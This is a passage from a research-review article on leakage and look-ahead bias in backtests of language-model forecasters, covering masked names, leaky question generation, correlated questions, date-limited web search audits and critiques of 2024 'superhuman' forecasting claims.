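| ChronoGPT, tuned | 0.59 | 1.22 |

This comparison isolates the effect of later text better than one between ChronoBERT and Llama, because the models in each row share a design. DatedGPT gained 0.45, or 14%, from later text. Some of that gain could reflect better language skills, since the 2024 model also did slightly better than the 2013 model on general tests. Ordinary models still did somewhat better than clean DatedGPT. The tuned Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.75 and the tuned Gemma-3-4B scored 3.82.

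Kelly and colleagues got the opposite result for the tuned PIT-4B. In a monthly test that ended in May 2020 and used the models' internal representations of news, the clean versions earned more than the 2024 version. Later text can therefore help or hurt models in the same series, depending on the task.

In some fields there are too few outcomes to tell whether later training text affects forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues added language models' readings of US central bank documents to forecasts of economic growth over about 50 quarters. Later training text seemed to change the forecast error by a few percent, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more.

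### Hiding company names

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried the other remedy, hiding names. They asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's stock, then replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. They also replaced well-known products, since a mention of a new iPhone would identify Apple. They then simulated buying stocks after good news and selling them short after bad news.

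The table gives average daily returns in hundredths of a percentage point. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021.

| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 |
| Collected from the web | Before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| Collected from the web | After the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 |

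Before the cutoff, hiding company names raised returns for both sets of headlines, though only the Thomson Reuters difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Returns should have fallen if GPT-3.5 had mainly been remembering past returns. Glasserman and Lin attribute the increase to a *distraction effect*, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with reading the headline.

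Glasserman and Lin give the example of the news that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. With the names shown, GPT-3.5 classified the news as bad for Allergan. With Allergan's name hidden, it classified the news as good, and the stock did rise 6%. Six months later the deal collapsed and the stock fell 15%. Glasserman and Lin suggest that GPT-3.5's first answer may have reflected training data about the collapse. They count this as distraction, but it is also information from after the forecast date. Better returns with names hidden therefore don't show that the model had no later information, because such information can make forecasts worse as well as better.

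### Turning countries into numbers

Researchers can also remove names from event records like those in MIRAI, a collection of which is called a *temporal knowledge graph*. The record of Australia's planned meeting with China might then become (day 307, actor 14, relation 36, actor 5). A model can still see that relation 36 often links actor 14 to actor 5, but not who the actors are.

Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of hiding names in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*. They gave language models a list of past records and asked them to complete a new one. Replacing names with numbers changed the share of correct first choices by only about 0.4 percentage points. The models apparently relied on patterns in the records, as a simple count would have in MIRAI's Australian example. This suggests that remembered outcomes did little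 to raise scores on that task, but it also means that the task didn't reward knowledge of politics.

### Why a lower score is ambiguous

A forecaster asked on October 1, 2023 whether Australia's prime minister would visit China in November could legitimately use what was known about the two countries' trade disputes and recent diplomacy. A model trained after the visit may also have reports of it in its training data. If the question is changed to "Will the leader of country 14 visit country 5?", the model can't use either the background or the reports of the visit.

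Two hypothetical models each have a Brier score of 0.12 on a set of such questions, and 0.20 once the names are hidden. The second row below shows the scores they would have had with the names visible but without knowing any outcomes. Testers can't observe these scores.

| Brier score (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Names shown, outcomes unknown | 0.19 | 0.13 |
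| Names hidden | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Inflation from leakage | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Loss of legitimate background | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The testers see the same drop of 0.08 for both models, although most of it comes from leakage for A and lost background for B. Repeating the comparison on questions from after the training cutoff can help separate the two effects, because hiding names there removes only background. Glasserman and Lin had a period after the cutoff, but it covered only 15 months and the two sets of headlines gave opposite results.

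A model may recognize an event even when the names are hidden, so an unchanged score doesn't rule out memory of the outcome. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's call with investors, with names, numbers, places and dates hidden. The text still mentioned wholesale backlogs, design centers and a change in the tax laws, and GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also recognized every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's.

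Those were long documents, mostly about very famous companies, so a short question about a minor event may be harder to recognize. But removing more detail to prevent recognition also removes information a forecaster needs. Even a model that can't name the company may recognize the period, for example from references to supply shortages and remote work.

### What would the model have forecast?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no such technique can recover a genuine forecast once a model has trained on the outcome. Testers want the answer the model would have given if its training had stopped at the forecast date, but they can only observe the answer from the model as it was actually trained.

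If a model correctly predicts the direction of growth in every past quarter, either skill or memory could explain its answers, and asking about more past quarters won't show which. Training the model to forget the outcomes won't either, because a worse score could mean that it has lost the information or that it has learned not to output it. A failed attempt to make the model recall an outcome doesn't prove that it lacks the information, since another prompt might succeed.

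The argument is sound for a tester who has only the model's answers. It doesn't rule out an estimate based on further evidence, such as a comparable model that never saw the outcomes, but that estimate is only as good as the comparison. It also doesn't make all explanations equally likely. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, it was still 98% accurate at predicting whether later US growth would exceed 2.5%. Its accuracy was 40% for quarters after its real cutoff. The second figure covers few quarters, but a drop that large makes memory by far the more plausible explanation.

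### Events that nobody could have predicted

Leakage is easier to detect when an event could not have been predicted from the information supplied to the model. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) bases a test on such events. If a model predicts them, it must have information from somewhere else.

Sarkar and Vafa asked a model to predict companies' future risks from calls with investors. Yan and Tang's poster for *DatedGPT* reports that the model mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of its answers based on calls from 2019, when the term did not exist. It also mentioned pandemics and supply chains more often when asked about 2020 than about 2019. A cautious analyst might have listed a pandemic as a risk in any year, but had no reason to single out 2020. Sarkar and Vafa also found look-ahead bias when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies.

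The test can show that a model has information about later events, but not how much that information improves its score on ordinary questions. Unpredictable events are also often famous, and models are especially likely to have memorized famous events.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) extends the idea to ordinary events by measuring recall separately for each one. The researchers give a model a company and a date, with no news, and ask whether the stock rose or fell, with "unknown" as a third option. In an example from their slides, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the model gave a probability of about 99.99% that Kodak's stock rose on July 29, 2020. The researchers then check whether the model's forecasts from news are more accurate for the cases it seems to recall.

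Slides from a conference *Discussion* of the work report that a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about a third. There was no significant effect after the training cutoff, which suggests that the cause was memory rather than some companies being easier to predict. This check is fairly weak, though, because, as Arunkumar and colleagues note, the probability of any answer other than "unknown" collapses after the cutoff, leaving little variation in recall to test.

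## How the choice of questions gives away answers

Even if a model has no knowledge of the outcome and reads only old documents, it can still learn about events after the forecast date from the questions themselves. Whoever assembles a backtest knows what happened, and this can affect which questions they include and how they word them.

### What an early answer reveals

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question someone might have asked in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so a backtest made in 2025 could include the question with the answer "no". She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before then. A forecaster who knew that the question had resolved by 2025 could infer "no" without knowing anything about her health.

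Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline usually leak in the other direction, toward yes, because they can resolve early only if the event happens. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, cites a Metaculus question on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 11, 2026. Lehmann collected resolved questions in August 2024, so this question's presence in the set was enough to show that the answer was yes.

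Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in two datasets. The first, from Halawi and colleagues (2024), consists of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of them had resolved early, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The second, PROPHET (2025), consists of questions that had resolved by August 2024. At least 10% of them were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by then.

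For a model with a Brier score of 0.18, knowing the answers to 10% of the questions would lower the score by about 0.018 if those questions were of average difficulty. Paleka and colleagues don't show that any model gained this much. To benefit, a model would have to know or guess that the questions had already resolved, although one trained on resolved questions might learn the pattern without reasoning about it.

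Early resolutions also make honest forecasters look worse. Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. When the sample included events that had happened before their deadlines but left out those still pending, the perfect forecasts looked too low. On Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 resolved events had deadlines after the data collection date. Including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

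### Questions written from later news

Leakage is harder to avoid when questions are written after the event. Several benchmarks have language models write such questions from news articles, which is much faster than waiting for people to write questions for tournaments. But the news mostly reports things that happened. Paleka and colleagues point out that schools closing in Nevada would make the news, but not schools staying open in Washington. Without a correction, the answer to most yes-or-no questions based on articles would be "yes".

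Questions written after the fact also tend to leave out subjects that no longer exist. Suppose a company shut down in early 2025. A forecaster in 2024 might reasonably have been asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. Someone writing questions from the news of late 2025 is unlikely to think of this one, because reporters have mostly stopped covering the company. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) calls this *survivorship bias* and warns that it leads to overestimates of performance in financial backtests.

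### How Daily Oracle makes its questions

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates questions from each day's news in four steps:

1. The system picks six articles a day from US news outlets, three at random and three from the day's biggest stories. A language model summarizes each article and identifies one new event. Articles without a new event are dropped.
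2. A stronger model writes two yes-or-no questions and two multiple-choice questions about the article, as if for people living a week or a month earlier. The first yes-or-no question must have the answer "yes" and the second "no".
3. The model adds three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.
4. A cheaper model gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria. For example, nobody should have been able to know the answer before the article came out, and the question should not reveal anything new. Questions need at least 13 of the 14 points.

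Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 31,510 questions for 2020 to 2024 and found that accuracy declined over time. Average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. Letting models search older news often improved accuracy, but it still declined over time.

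Many of these answers were about events before the models' training cutoffs, so they were not forecasts. GPT-4's stated cutoff was April 2023, so questions about 2020 to 2022 partly tested its memory. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% per year before the cutoff and 19% per year after it. Either memory of the earlier outcomes or recency could explain the difference.

### Could anyone have asked these questions beforehand?

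One of Daily Oracle's questions is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this before it happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they admit the judgment is subjective.

Daily Oracle's filter was supposed to remove questions unsuitable as forecasts. Dai and colleagues had four people apply the same criteria to 60 questions, and the filter's decisions to accept or reject a question matched the human consensus 85% of the time. But on whether the answer was unknowable before publication, the four people agreed little more than chance would produce, scoring 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One published example is the question of how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross,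 which astronomers had worked out years earlier.

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether the wording gave answers away. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones without any documents. Its training data could not have included the outcomes, and they considered it too weak to do much real forecasting. The main text reports over 80% accuracy on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, while the appendix reports up to 80% on the four-option ones. When they recreated the question-writing process with newer models and better prompts, DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-option questions right. On balanced yes-or-no questions written by people, where guessing would score 50%, it got 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold, another forecasting platform.

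None of the eight models that Dai and colleagues tested averaged more than 78% on the multiple-choice questions in any year. Unlike DeBERTa, these models were not trained on Daily Oracle's questions and had less opportunity to learn their patterns, so the wording may not have inflated their scores much. The larger risk is that a developer could greatly improve a forecaster's score by training it on such questions, without improving its forecasts.

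Dai and colleagues acknowledge that writing questions from news overlooks events that never happen. They respond that questions from forecasting platforms have problems too. They judged only 28% of a random sample of 50 to be well defined, and the platforms had few questions before late 2022. They claim that their own questions are better for studying trends, but not that they are of higher quality.

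That is a reasonable defense of their main finding. If the wording gives away answers equally often in every month, it raises accuracy throughout and can't produce a decline. The defense doesn't cover the accuracy levels, and the paper doesn't address the DeBERTa result.

### Why mirror-image questions help only partly

Requiring a "no" question for every "yes" question prevents a model from doing well by always answering "yes". In an earlier paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and others used a similar method, slightly changing questions so that they resolved the opposite way. They also told the question-writing model to hide that it was working from an article.

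But forecasters can still score better on a balanced dataset by knowing how it was made. Suppose it includes the Omira Street question and a matching question about the next block with the opposite answer. An honest forecaster gives both a probability close to zero and gets Brier scores of about 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. A forecaster who knows nothing more about Detroit, but knows that half the answers are "yes", gives both 50% and gets a much better average of 0.25.

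Details from the article can also remain in both versions. One Daily Oracle question is whether a House committee would vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. A forecaster can learn from either version that the bill exists and that the committee may vote on it. The negated version may also be worded oddly. Another question is whether the key witness in Donald Trump's New York trial would be "someone other than Michael Cohen", which suggests that the writer started from the true answer and negated it.

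Asking for a name instead of a yes or no removes the bias toward "yes" but not the leaks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used questions such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. Over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer in their text, even though the model writing them had been instructed not to include it. A second model rewrote the leaking questions, which fixed about 90% of them, and a text search removed the rest. A model trained on the unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, but it improved when trained after the leaks were removed.

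News reports can also come out well after the event, so the answer may be public before the question's supposed resolution date. For their test set, the researchers had a model search for the earliest date on which each answer was known. They kept only the questions that resolved after May 2025, 64% of those they checked.

### Twenty questions about one election

Related questions create a different problem, because one lucky guess can improve the answers to many of them. A benchmark might have 20 yes-or-no questions about policy in the year after an election that candidates A and B are equally likely to win. Each question has a 75% chance of resolving "yes" if A wins and 25% if B wins, and the questions are otherwise independent.

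A calibrated forecaster who doesn't know the winner gives every question 50%. A second assumes A will win and gives every question 75%, while a third assumes B will win and gives every question 25%.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score if A wins | Expected Brier score if B wins | Overall | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Bets on A | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 45% |
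| Bets on B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 45% |

The forecaster who bets on A comes first if at least 13 of the 20 questions resolve "yes". That happens about 90% of the time if A wins and almost never if B wins. The calibrated forecaster has the best expected score but usually finishes second.

If the questions were unrelated and each had a 50% chance of resolving "yes", the expected scores would be the same, but the calibrated forecaster would come first about 74% of the time. The Brier score still rewards honest forecasts on average, and the ranking rewards gambling only because the outcomes depend on the same election.

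Some human forecasters deliberately structure their answers to maximize their chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who did this, but they say it's unclear whether language models do the same. A model can benefit even without a strategy. If testers compare many models with different biases, the top scorer may simply have been biased toward the actual election result.

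Leakage also improves scores more when questions are related. A model that had learned that A won, but none of the 20 questions' outcomes, could forecast 75% on each and lower its expected score from 0.25 to 0.19.

### Different topics, different results

The mix of topics can also change how well models appear to forecast. According to a breakdown reproduced by Paleka and colleagues, about half of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts. Sports accounted for about half of the questions from Polymarket. *WorldReasoner* (2026) drew its questions mostly from news articles, and 58% of them were about politics, culture or health.

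*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared four language models with prices on Polymarket and Kalshi. Overall, the models' Brier scores were 0.022 to 0.046 worse than the market's. On standard sports bets, which made up more than half the test, the models came within 0.004 of the market. A benchmark with only those questions would have made the models look nearly as good as the market, while one without them would have shown a much larger gap. For this reason, Xu and colleagues warn against ranking models across benchmarks.

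### Choosing questions without using the outcome

To prevent leaks from early resolution, Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question only if testers could by now have confirmed any of its possible outcomes. If a question has a deadline, the deadline must have passed, even if the event happened years earlier. The question about Queen Elizabeth became usable only after her hundredth birthday in April 2026. Lehmann recommends the same rule, which would have removed very few of the Metaculus events. The rule is more restrictive for long-range forecasting, since testers can't use a question with a 2040 deadline until 2040.

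Numbers in questions need a similar safeguard. One Daily Oracle question asks whether a recall of apple juice would grow to 133,500 cases, a figure that evidently came from the article. Testers can avoid this by fixing a rule for setting thresholds in advance. Wang and colleagues used the previous quarter's figure for their question about UK growth, and ForecastBench asks whether a country will have more conflict events in a 30-day period than its average over the previous 360 days. However, such templates produce narrow questions, and Paleka and colleagues compare answering them to predicting time series rather than making judgments about world events.

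A more flexible solution is to write the questions before the events. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models do this in the fall of 2025, starting from news articles and company forecasts. The models researched each topic on the web, wrote 14,073 questions and filtered them down to 1,499. The questions resolved by the end of the year, and 29% of the answers were "yes", close to the rate of about 30% on Metaculus. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), the rate was 15% among ForecastBench questions from forecasting platforms. News can therefore be a good source of questions if the writer doesn't know the outcomes, and forecasters normally face more questions that resolve "no" than "yes".

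Testers should also report how well a model does when it sees only the question. Tao and colleagues did this for the four models in ForecastGym, which scored between 0.258 and 0.300, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The wording therefore didn't give those models a useful advantage. A model that has never trained on such questions may miss patterns that a trained one would find, so a test like the one with DeBERTa is a useful addition. A score better than guessing doesn't prove leakage, because background knowledge can help a model answer a fair question.

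None of this solves the problem of related questions. ForecastGym allows at most one question per event, but different events can still depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues recommend running backtests over several separate periods with different forecast dates. If some forecast dates come before the election and others after it, a lucky guess about the winner can help only with the earlier forecasts.

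## How date-limited web search returns later information

Even if a question doesn't reveal its answer, a model may find the answer while researching it. Most forecasting agents search the web because a model's training data doesn't include the latest news. In a backtest, the tester has to stop the model from reading anything written after the forecast date.

Testers usually put a date limit on the search. Suppose the forecast date is November 11, 2021. The model writes a search query, and the tester's software limits the search to pages from before that date. The search engine compares the limit with the date it has recorded for each page, ranks the pages that pass, and returns a list of links. The software then downloads the pages and passes their text to the model.

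The date limit filters pages only by their recorded date. The search engine still ranks them with its current algorithm, and the software downloads each page as it exists today.

### Old dates on new information

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, describe four ways later information gets past a date limit. The most obvious is that people update pages. One of their questions, which opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a database of North Korean missile launches that first appeared in 2017, but its publisher had kept adding launches through 2023.

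A page can also leak the answer when its main text hasn't changed. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article about nuclear deterrence in East Asia. The article itself contained no later information, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Some pages show the wrong date. For a 2021 question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one search result was a page tracking candidates in the 2020 US election. The page listed its last update as 2020, but it contained the information that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A tester who also checked the date on the page would have accepted it.

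Fourth, a page can reveal an outcome by what it leaves out. Another question from 2021 was whether there would be a war between the US and Iran by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that listed no such war, so a model could infer that the answer was no. The timeline's web address includes the date June 2025, so a simple check of the address would have caught this page. Other pages that cover events up to the present would be harder to spot.

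### Ranking with hindsight

A search can leak information even if every page it returns is old and unchanged. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began. A search for "jan 6" before 2020 returned an article about how the Electoral College works, apparently because of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. (The top result for that search was simply misdated.)

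A search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022 also returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the Hamas attack on Israel that made the date famous happened in 2023. A comparison search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned nothing about the battle.

These examples are suggestive, but nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine to see what it would have returned. Congress normally counts electoral votes on January 6, so the date already had some connection to the Electoral College. Paleka and colleagues say they can only hypothesize about the cause.

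In the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a 2024 LessWrong post, Gwern Branwen explained how search ranking could affect a forecast. If commentators disagree about whether Israel will attack Iran, and Israel then attacks, the articles that predicted it will rise in the rankings, while many of those that argued against it will sink or disappear. A model that searches later will mostly read the correct predictions. This selection makes the outcome easier to guess, even though none of the articles reports it.

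### An audit of two search engines

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often date limits fail, using 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the limit set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from each engine. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

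Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then read each page and scored its leakage from 0 to 4. A score of 2 meant a weak hint about the outcome, 3 a major one, and 4 that the page stated the answer or let the reader work it out. For a question about whether two countries would ratify a treaty, a report that one country's parliament had begun considering the treaty would score 3.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
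|---|---|---|
| Pages examined | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 2 or more | 94% | 96% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 3 or more | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 4 | 41% | 55% |

Leakage was more common for older questions. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the date limit was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. Pages have had less time to change since a recent date, so moving the forecast date forward helps with this problem as well as with training cutoffs, but doesn't solve it.

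The figures for whole questions depend heavily on the accuracy of the model that scored the pages. Two people checked 134 pages, and the model's score matched theirs 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. Most of the disagreements were between neighboring scores. That is reasonably good for a single page, but each question has about 100 pages, and one page wrongly scored as a leak is enough to count the question as leaking. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 500, about 18% of questions with no real leak would appear to have one. The 134 pages were too few to rule out that error rate, so the 41% and 55% figures could be somewhat too high, although the examples leave little doubt that the problem is common.

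### What leaked pages do to a score

El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff, using different groups of the pages Google had returned.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 only | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
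| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

When the pages contained no leaks, the model did about as well as it would have by answering 50% every time. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, fell by more than half when the pages strongly leaked the outcome.

Surprisingly, pages stating the answer didn't bring the score closer to zero. The median of 0.014 means that half the forecasts were within about 12 percentage points of the outcome, so a minority of bad misses must account for most of the average. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes misread a single page, and that the pages scoring 3 helped correct the error. The prompt may also have contributed. It stated that the conditions for resolving the question had "not yet been satisfied", which could have led the model to discount a page reporting that they had been.

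The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 does not estimate how much leakage inflates a typical backtest. The researchers chose these 93 questions because each had at least one page that stated the answer. They also removed the clean pages from the leaking groups, whereas a real search would return a few leaks among dozens of other pages, where the model might overlook them. The forecasting model had almost no skill on these questions without leaks, so it had more to gain from them than a better forecaster would.

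El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model to score the pages and make the forecasts is another weakness, because the model may misread a page the same way both times. I think a bigger problem is that the model knew the correct answer when it scored the pages. A page whose later information pointed to the wrong answer was unlikely to get a 3 or 4, so the leaking groups contained mostly helpful leaks, whereas some leaks in a real backtest would mislead the model.

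Even so, a much weaker effect would still matter. If 41% of a benchmark's questions showed the same improvement and the rest showed none, the average Brier score would fall by about 0.055, nearly three times the gap between superforecasters and the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025.

The experiment also offers a little evidence that hindsight in search rankings doesn't reveal much by itself. The clean pages came from Google's current rankings, yet they barely improved the forecasts. But the experiment used only one weak forecaster, and a stronger model might make better use of the selection of pages.

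### "Near human" and "superhuman" in 2024

In 2024, several papers reported that language models could forecast about as well as human crowds. Two of the best known relied on backtests with date-limited search.

The more careful study was *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024). Their system broke each question into smaller ones, searched two news services, and rated the articles it found for relevance. It then gave GPT-4, and a version of GPT-4 they had trained on successful forecasts, summaries of the 15 most relevant articles. It averaged six forecasts, leaving out the extremes, to get its final answer.

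Halawi and colleagues tested their system on 914 questions that opened after the models' training cutoffs. The system forecast each question as of several dates, five at most, and for each forecast the news services returned only articles published by that date. The researchers spaced the dates using the question's scheduled closing date rather than the day it resolved, so that the dates wouldn't hint at the answer when a question resolved early.

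The system's Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. According to the abstract, it "nears the crowd aggregate of competitive forecasters, and in some settings surpasses it". It surpassed the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the question was in its early stages, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. These conditions held for 22% of the forecasts. On those, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247, both barely better than the 0.25 that results from answering 50% every time.

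In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, objected to the word "nears". It pointed out that Halawi and colleagues call a difference of 0.02 a large margin elsewhere in their paper, so a gap of 0.03 is hardly close. FutureSearch disclosed that it would lose business if simple systems could match human forecasters, but it also called the Halawi paper the best of the four it reviewed.

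Leakage could have made the system look better than it was. Giving GPT-4 the news articles improved its score from 0.206 to 0.186, and some of that gain may have come from updated articles. The audit by El Lahib and colleagues didn't cover these news services, so its leakage rates may not apply. But leaks usually help the model, so without them the gap with the crowd would probably have been at least 0.03, and the finding that the system was worse than the crowd is fairly safe.

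In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), working with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, announced a "superhuman" bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot was GPT-4o with a detailed prompt to search for articles, list reasons for and against, and settle on a probability. On 177 past Metaculus questions, they reported 87.7% accuracy for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd. In this backtest, mentioned earlier, the bot's Brier score beat the crowd's only after a statistical adjustment to its forecasts but not to the crowd's.

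Critics quickly found problems with the search. According to the technical report, the bot used the search engine's date limit to avoid leaking answers. One test question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the LessWrong version of the announcement, searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a date limit of October 1, 2023. Google dated the first result August 2022, but the article contained updates from April 19, 2024. The bot's code also checked the publication date in each page's metadata, but this article's metadata also gave a date in 2022. The example shows that the date limit could fail on a test question, but not that the bot read this article or that the article improved the forecast.

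Danny Halawi, the earlier paper's lead author, then ran the bot's code on 324 newer questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could state that Mike Johnson had become speaker of the US House in late October 2023. Phan and colleagues had assumed that the model's training data ended that month, and their test included a question about this event.

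The rerun is good evidence that the bot couldn't match the crowd in general, but it doesn't show how much search leakage had inflated the original result. Halawi used the same search code, so later pages could have helped the bot on the new questions too. The bot might instead have done worse because GPT-4o had learned fewer of the outcomes in training, because the new questions were harder for it, or by chance. One commenter wanted someone else to repeat the rerun before trusting it.

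After a comment on Manifold by AdamK, probably the co-author Adam Khoja, Habryka looked at FiveThirtyNine's code again and confirmed that it also checked metadata for the date of a page's last update. He still doubted that this was reliable. Paleka and colleagues also say the bot filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. Phan and colleagues wrote in the announcement that by "superhuman" they meant roughly the accuracy of a crowd, not superiority in every respect. They compared this to calling image classifiers superhuman even though specially altered images can fool them. The LessWrong version of the announcement introduces FiveThirtyNine simply as "an AI forecasting bot".

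FutureSearch found similar or worse problems in the other two papers. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* compared Manifold's forecasts from April 15, 2024, with forecasts that a model made later, and relied on Google's date limit to hide the news in between. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* had a statistical problem. It tested only 31 questions and treated two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. By that standard, its human crowd, which scored about 0.19, was equivalent to someone who always answered 50%.

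### Adding more filters

Later systems combine several safeguards. For example, the forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, by Kevin Murphy, uses four, each of which can miss some later information.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Date limit | Restricts Brave, a search engine, to pages dated before the forecast date | Updated or misdated pages |
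| Classifier | Has a language model read each result and drop those with later information | Leaks that the model doesn't recognize |
| Dated data tools | Supply prices, statistics and old versions of Wikipedia pages up to the forecast date | Past figures that someone has since revised |
| Blocked sites | Stop the agent from opening pages likely to show the answer, such as the question's own page on a prediction market | Other sites that report the outcome |

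Revised figures are a familiar problem in finance. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed the earnings it had reported for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer show the original numbers. A backtest set in 2000 could therefore use earnings figures that have the correct date but that no investor had seen at the time.

Murphy tested the safeguards by having a second language model recheck 2,272 search results from questions with a forecast date in October 2025. It found later information in 341 of the results, or 15%, even though all had passed Brave's date limit. The classifier had caught 320 of these, and the other 21 reached the agent, making up about 1.5% of the results it received.

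That percentage makes the remaining leakage look smaller than it is, because the agent reads many results for each question. At least one leak got through on 14 (18%) of the 76 questions for which the agent searched the web. The audit doesn't show whether these leaks changed any forecasts.

The classifier also dropped 30% (577) of the results that the second model considered clean. It rejected one page about the usual weather in Dijon because the page mentioned June 2025. Losing good evidence can make forecasts worse, so a strict filter may make a model seem less capable than it is.

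The second model also made mistakes. It flagged a page about the conflict in Ethiopia because the page linked to an update dated three days after the forecast date, although the page's own text contained nothing from after that date. No person checked all the verdicts, so the 1.5% is the second model's estimate of the first model's errors.

Even a perfect classifier could make a backtest too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have been misleading before someone updated it. Suppose a newspaper predicts in March that a peace deal will fail, then adds a note to the article in June that the two sides have signed. A forecaster in March might have believed the prediction. The classifier removes the whole article because of the note, so the model in the backtest never sees the prediction. The claim-level audits described earlier can't correct this, because they check only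 the evidence that a model used.

None of the four safeguards addresses ranking, since an old article that ranks higher because its prediction came true contains no later information for a classifier to detect. To keep later events from affecting the ranking, Paleka and colleagues suggest either a simple search method that matches words or a search model trained before the forecast date. Either would probably find less useful articles than a modern search engine, so the forecasting model might do worse than it could have with the best search tools available at the time.

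## Replaying the past from stored archives

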